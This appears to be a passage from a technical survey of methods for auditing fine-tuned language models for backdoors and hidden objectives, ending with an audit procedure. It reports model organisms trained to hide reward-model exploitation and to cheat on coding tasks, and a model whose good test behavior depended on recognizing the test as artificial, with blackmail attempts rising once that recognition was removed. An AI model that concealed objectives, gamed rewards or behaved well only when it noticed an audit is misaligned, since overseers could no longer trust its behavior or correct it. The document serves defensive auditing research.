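Finding a word is also easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested backdoor detection on LoRA fine-tunes, using AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A method based on singular vectors of the weight difference reached 0.456, and a detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.565. The paper's own method, which follows the weights over the course of training, scored 0.232 without reference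 examples of backdoors and 0.721 with them. These results mean that a large or unusual weight difference isn't by itself evidence of a backdoor. They don't contradict the good word rankings, because the updates covered only two kinds of attention matrix.

### Readouts at the start of the response

The J-lens, which shows the words a vector makes a model more likely to write, can detect an implanted objective on prompts where the model behaves normally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

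One model had learned to exploit biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. People find this objective hard to uncover, and Kocher and colleagues note that some teams in auditing competitions failed after tens of hours of work. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of the response to three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touch on one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. For all three, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 tokens. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

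The two words appeared among others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and the team knew which ones to count. An auditor who didn't know this would do better to list the words that appear in the suspect model but not in the comparison model, then check how many such words turn up when comparing two harmless fine-tunes.

The other model had first read synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat, which made it misbehave more broadly. Later safety training corrected this in chat but not in agentic coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the team counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the top ten at the colon after "Assistant", at an "I" supplied as the first word of the response, and over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself.

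The signal was strongest at the supplied "I" and weaker on the tokens the model generated itself. A clean comparison model showed almost no signal. No version of the model showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

The words were already prominent after the model had processed the documents and before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. At that stage, they may reflect the documents' subject matter rather than a settled intention. Reinforcement learning made the words more prominent and safety training made them less prominent, so their prominence does track the behavior to some extent, but their presence doesn't establish that a model will act on them.

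"Fake" is also ambiguous because it can refer to deception within a task or to the task itself being artificial. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" because the model had recognized the deception. When a test gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" seemed to show that the model had recognized the scenario as artificial. After the team removed the directions for such words, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Good behavior in an audit can thus depend partly on the model recognizing the audit. If the lens shows "fictional" on a test prompt, auditors have reason to make the prompt more realistic before trusting the result.

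### Auditors that read only text

An auditor can also ignore the probabilities and read what the two models write. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built diffing agents to do this. Each agent is a language model that sends prompts of its own choosing to the two models, then reports either a consistent difference or none. It can request up to five samples at a time, for up to ten rounds. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times from different starting prompts.

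As a control, the team gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. It reported few. This check takes little work and belongs in any audit that relies on a language model's judgment, because a model asked to find differences tends to report some even when there are none.

The team then gave one copy a hidden rule, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was better at finding the behavior than the condition that triggered it. For example, when the rule was to change the indentation of Python code if a prompt mentioned an animal, the diffing agent found the change in indentation but not the trigger. On subtler rules like this one, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only one model. An agent that sees only one model cannot know that two-space indentation is unusual for that model.

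Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that work from fixed prompts. In their baseline, a language model lists the differences between paired responses to 1,000 real user prompts, a program groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a claim. The other method runs the responses through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and finds features that are active more often for one model than the other. On new prompts, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate and interesting, and they applied about equally often. The baseline's claims were easier to use. For example, the baseline produced the claim that one version of Gemini "uses tables", while the sparse autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens.

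Both methods found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice, although the baseline's claim applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. A difference at that rate produces dozens of examples in 1,000 prompts, which is enough to form a group, but a difference that affects 1 prompt in 10,000 would produce too few.

Both also failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, as did the diffing agent. All three instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model does make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to make it, and even on those the fine-tuned model did so in fewer than 7% of responses, no more often than the original. Google DeepMind's team attributes the failures to the test model's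 many side effects. That may be right, but real fine-tunes have side effects too, and an agent that stops at the first solid difference will keep reporting them. Giving the agent a list of known differences to ignore would be an easy improvement to try.

### An audit procedure

The evidence supports the following order of work, in which the early steps need the least access.

1. Choose the model that the fine-tune started from as the reference, and run every later step on two copies of it as well. A developer who has the training prompts should also train a control on them with normal answers. An outside auditor usually can't, and can use harmless fine-tunes of the same model instead. These show what any fine-tuning does, but not what exposure to a particular trigger does.
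2. Assemble prompts from ordinary use, from the field where the model will work, and from areas where a hidden behavior would matter, such as code, requests for advice and harmful requests. Include questions about the model itself. Make pairs that differ in one condition, such as the date, the language, the user's stated identity or whether the model has tools.
3. Let diffing agents compare the two models' text, and test each claim on new prompts. If a behavior appears in none of 3,000 random prompts, its rate among such prompts is probably below 1 in 1,000. This gives no bound for other kinds of prompt.
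4. Replay the fine-tuned model's responses. Measure the user's turn as well as the response, and look separately at the first tokens, the point where thinking ends and the answer begins, and isolated peaks later on. Sort by peak divergence instead of the mean, and set formatting aside before reading the top positions.
5. Sample amplified text at several values of $\alpha$, from ordinary prompts and from vague openings without the chat template. Replay anything suspicious through both models.
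6. Rank tokens by the weight difference and by Diff Mining, since the two can fail on different models. Apply the J-lens to the user's turn, to the token that opens the assistant's turn and to the first word of the response. Fix the words to look for in advance, with control words of similar frequency.
7. Turn each lead into a prediction about behavior. Add the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts, take it away again, and sample many responses from the fine-tuned model, the reference and the control.

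Most signals justify only a further test:

| Signal | Access needed | What an auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A difference in text that holds on new prompts | Text from both models | The behavior exists, at about the measured rate for such prompts |
| High divergence at a position | Log-probabilities for a chosen text | The models' predictions differ there; swapping tokens can show whether it matters |
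| A behavior in amplified text | Logits from both models at each step | Training made it more likely; its real rate is unknown |
| A striking word from Diff Mining | Logits from both models on ordinary text | The training may have involved this subject |
| A striking word from the weight difference | Both models' weights | The same; a trigger need not exist |
| A word in the J-lens readout | Weights of the models under comparison | The concept may be active; its role is unknown |
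| A trigger that changes the fine-tuned model but neither the reference nor the control | Text from all three | The model has a conditional behavior that this training introduced |

The last row needs only text, so an auditor with limited access can still confirm a backdoor that someone else has found. Weights and log-probabilities mainly help with the harder task of working out which prompts to try.
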